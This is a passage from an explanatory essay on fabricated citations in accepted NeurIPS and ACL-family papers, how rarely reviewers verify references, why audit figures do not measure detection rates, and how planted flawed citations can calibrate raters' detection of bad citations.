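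The best-known case comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified these citations by hand and, as mentioned earlier, found that two-thirds were complete inventions. Ansari judged that about a third also misused a real identifier, such as a working link to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who only checked that the link opened would have found nothing wrong. Two others were obviously unfinished, including one whose author was "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers could have caught these two without opening a source, so the fact that they were published is strong evidence that no one read those entries attentively.

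Computational linguistics conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences of 2024 and 2025 and found 295 with at least one non-existent citation, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers. Most of the 295 papers had only one or two suspicious references among several dozen, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

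### How reviewers treat references

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits. Of the 94 who gave valid answers, 30 answered questions about reviewing. Seven of these (23.3%) said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 (60%) skimmed it and five (16.7%) didn't check it. Twenty-four of the 30 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

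Even reviewers who look at references usually don't check whether the cited papers exist. When asked what they check for, 28 reviewers chose missing related work and only ten chose whether the papers exist. Two said they frequently clicked a link to confirm that a paper was real, and 15 said they rarely or never did.

With only 30 reviewers, the 95% interval for the share who check carefully runs from about 12% to 41%. The true share may also be lower than 23.3%, because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. If 23.3% is right and a paper has four randomly chosen reviewers, the chance that at least one checks the references carefully is 1 − 0.767<sup>4</sup>, or about 65%. Either careful checking often doesn't include confirming that papers exist, or reviewers catch many fake references that never become public. The survey answers suggest the first explanation, but we can't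 rule out the second from the published papers.

### Why these are not detection rates

arXiv's moderation lets through 78.8% of non-existent citations, but the other 21.2% is not a detection rate, because moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They reject whole manuscripts, usually for other reasons, and any fake references go with them. The published figures imply that rejected manuscripts contained roughly 5% of all submitted references, so rejecting manuscripts at random would have stopped about 5% of the fakes. The remaining 16 points may arise only because careless manuscripts tend to have both fake references and other problems.

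A reviewer may also notice a fake reference and still recommend the paper. When Xu and colleagues asked what people would do about a single incorrect citation, such as one with the wrong year, 61 of the 94 respondents said they would mention it in their minor comments, and only four said they would reject the paper. A rater's flag is therefore a much more direct sign of detection than a decision on a whole manuscript.

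All 100 fake citations in the NeurIPS figures were in published papers, so the detection rate among them is zero by definition. The figures don't show how many others reviewers caught. The same 100 would be left in print if reviewers had stopped 50 of 150 fake citations, a third, or 900 of 1,000, which is 90%. GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, and NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its 21,575 submissions. Authors may also have added some of the fake references after review, when reviewers could no longer catch them.

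The study of biology preprints avoids part of this problem by starting with the version before journal review. But it includes only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it misses any that reviewers rejected because of their references. Also, some of the unmatched references may be real. If 30% were real papers missing from the databases, and all stayed in the published versions, 79% of the invented references would have survived, not 85.3%.

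An imperfect answer key affects all these audits. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers, but they confirmed a fake in only 295 when they checked by hand. They confirmed one in about 5% of papers with one flagged reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Xu and colleagues audited 2.2 million citations and confirmed 739 of the 2,530 that their software flagged. The manual check took 16 people about a month.

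Some of the confirmed errors aren't AI inventions, either. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper in 16 different papers and traced it to the citation button on a conference website. The audits also miss other flaws. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned their field's conferences or arXiv, and stopped at the first fake in each paper. All these audits mainly check whether the cited work exists, so they provide almost no evidence about citations to real papers that don't support the claim.

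### Combining observation with planted items

Preference votes and published papers come from people working under their usual time pressure and incentives. They can show that bad citations often get approved and which kinds of answer people reward, but not what share of the flaws people catch. Planted items can measure that share, though under partly artificial conditions, because the policy didn't produce the flaws and raters may recognize the tests.

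A rating team can use its ordinary votes to check whether planted citations are more conspicuous than natural bad ones. Experts could label the citations in a sample of natural answers. The team could then estimate how much a non-supporting citation lowers an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the model that wrote it fixed, and compare that with the effect of a planted one. If a natural non-supporting citation lowers the chance by 4 percentage points and a planted one lowers it by 15, the planted flaws are probably too conspicuous and the detection rate they give is too high. The comparison is imperfect because natural flaws may come with other features that voters like or dislike, while the team assigned the planted ones at random. But it uses votes that the team is already collecting, and the experts don't have to find every flaw in the queue.
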